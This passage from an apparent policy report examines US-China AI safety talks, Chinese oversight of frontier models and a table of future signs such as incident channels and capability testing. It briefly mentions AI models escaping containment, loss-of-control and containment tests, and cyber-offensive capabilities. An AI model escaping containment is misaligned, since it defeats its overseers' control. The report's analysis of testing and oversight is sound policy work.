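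- Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content, timing or application.
- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

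VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. The understanding resembles the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both concern what armed forces do, so neither gives a Chinese ministry a reason to call Moonshot about its test network.

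Who negotiates also matters. At the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The new talks began under a trade mechanism that involves China's commerce ministry. The ministry can control exports of models, but it has no known laboratory for testing them. If it negotiated a safety agreement, it might start implementing it by adding a question to its export registration form.

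Neither government has made cooperation easy for the other. In September Trump said that America would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His administration tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In an article cited in Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Chinese state media accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Chinese developers also complained to Graylin that companies short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on tests.

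Even so, some people at the Shanghai conference saw room for a limited arrangement. They cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set out ways for the American and Soviet navies to avoid dangerous encounters while remaining rivals. For AI, the American and Chinese governments could agree on categories of incident, a reporting format and a threshold for sending an alert. Companies would then have to record the facts needed for these reports, but neither government would need to approve the other's models.

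Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes an economist who thinks Trump is less able to deliver on promises since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. An incident channel needs little from Congress, so a long delay in setting one up would be better evidence of the two governments' priorities than of Trump's limits in Congress.

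### When alarm leads elsewhere

Fear of a powerful model can make a government want one of its own. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public because of what the model could do to computer security. Chinese officials sought access but did not get it, according to ChinaFile. China's official response was muted, but security companies aligned with the state called for domestic developers to build "Mythos-class" models, as FDD reported. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued that those who first used agents and computing power to build new attack and defence systems would win in cyber conflict.

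These companies would profit from such a programme, so their calls for one are weak evidence of government policy. There is also a reasonable defensive case for it, because a hospital can repair security flaws sooner if Chinese engineers have a tool that finds them. But attackers can use the same tool against a hospital, and a country that believes it is behind will be reluctant to delay the tool for safety tests.

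Alarm could also bring more state ownership. Graylin reports that central and local governments already want shares in start-ups, but companies that want to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. A state owner with voting rights could order tests and delay a launch. It could also order a cyber weapon and have the managers responsible for building it decide whether it was safe.

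Closed weights would keep Moonshot's next model from criminals, but they would also make it harder for foreign researchers to find flaws such as the weak controls that a British test exposed in Kimi K3. Chinese officials could do this testing themselves, provided they shared serious findings with other developers.

China's handling of software flaws is a discouraging precedent. Since September 2021 companies have had to report newly found flaws in their products to MIIT within 48 hours. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers, who could use some flaws before anyone repaired them. A duty to report dangerous abilities in AI models could have a similar effect if the reports went mainly to people who wanted to use those abilities. It therefore matters whether a bad test result leads to a delay, a safeguard or a warning, and not only whether the state tests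 models.

### Dates and signs to watch

The table lists events that would show the party-state using its powers against frontier risk, and weaker evidence that people could mistake for them. Several dates are estimates based on companies' plans or earlier timetables.

| When to look | Convincing sign | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026, G20 summit | The two governments define a reportable AI incident and name the offices that handle alerts | Another statement about human control |
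| Early 2027, Hong Kong listings of Moonshot and DeepSeek | A prospectus discloses that officials delayed or restricted a model because of a capability test | A general warning that rules may change |
| Spring 2027, if CAC repeats its AI campaign | CAC names and penalises a developer for hiding an escape or skipping a dangerous-capability test | Totals of websites and apps punished |
| Spring to autumn 2027, final export catalogue | The ministry names an examiner and a threshold for the ban on malicious-code technology, and applies both to general-purpose models | Automatic licences based on companies' own reports |
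| Around mid-2027, Kimi K4 | Moonshot gives officials cyber, biological and loss-of-control results before it releases the weights | A high refusal rate |
| July 2027, World AI Conference | Leaders give one agency the power to test frontier models and stop a release | A new framework or pledge |
| By the end of 2027, mandatory agent standard | The standard requires containment tests, including for models still in development | Rules only on what users may authorise |
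| At any time, filing instructions | CAC or a provincial office asks for dangerous-capability results in the filing file | More questions about forbidden content |

A published penalty would probably change behaviour the most, because every developer would learn what the state had punished. A change to the documents companies must file would be easier to confirm, because companies would need instructions on what to submit and their law firms would write about those instructions within weeks.

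A refused release would be the hardest to detect. CAC publishes only the filings it accepts, and a developer told to wait could blame a shortage of chips. Outsiders could look for a flagship model that its developer sells abroad but that stays off CAC's list for months. They still wouldn't know whether officials had objected to a dangerous ability or to an answer about Taiwan. To find out, they would need the official reason, a disclosure to investors or an account from someone who saw the test results.
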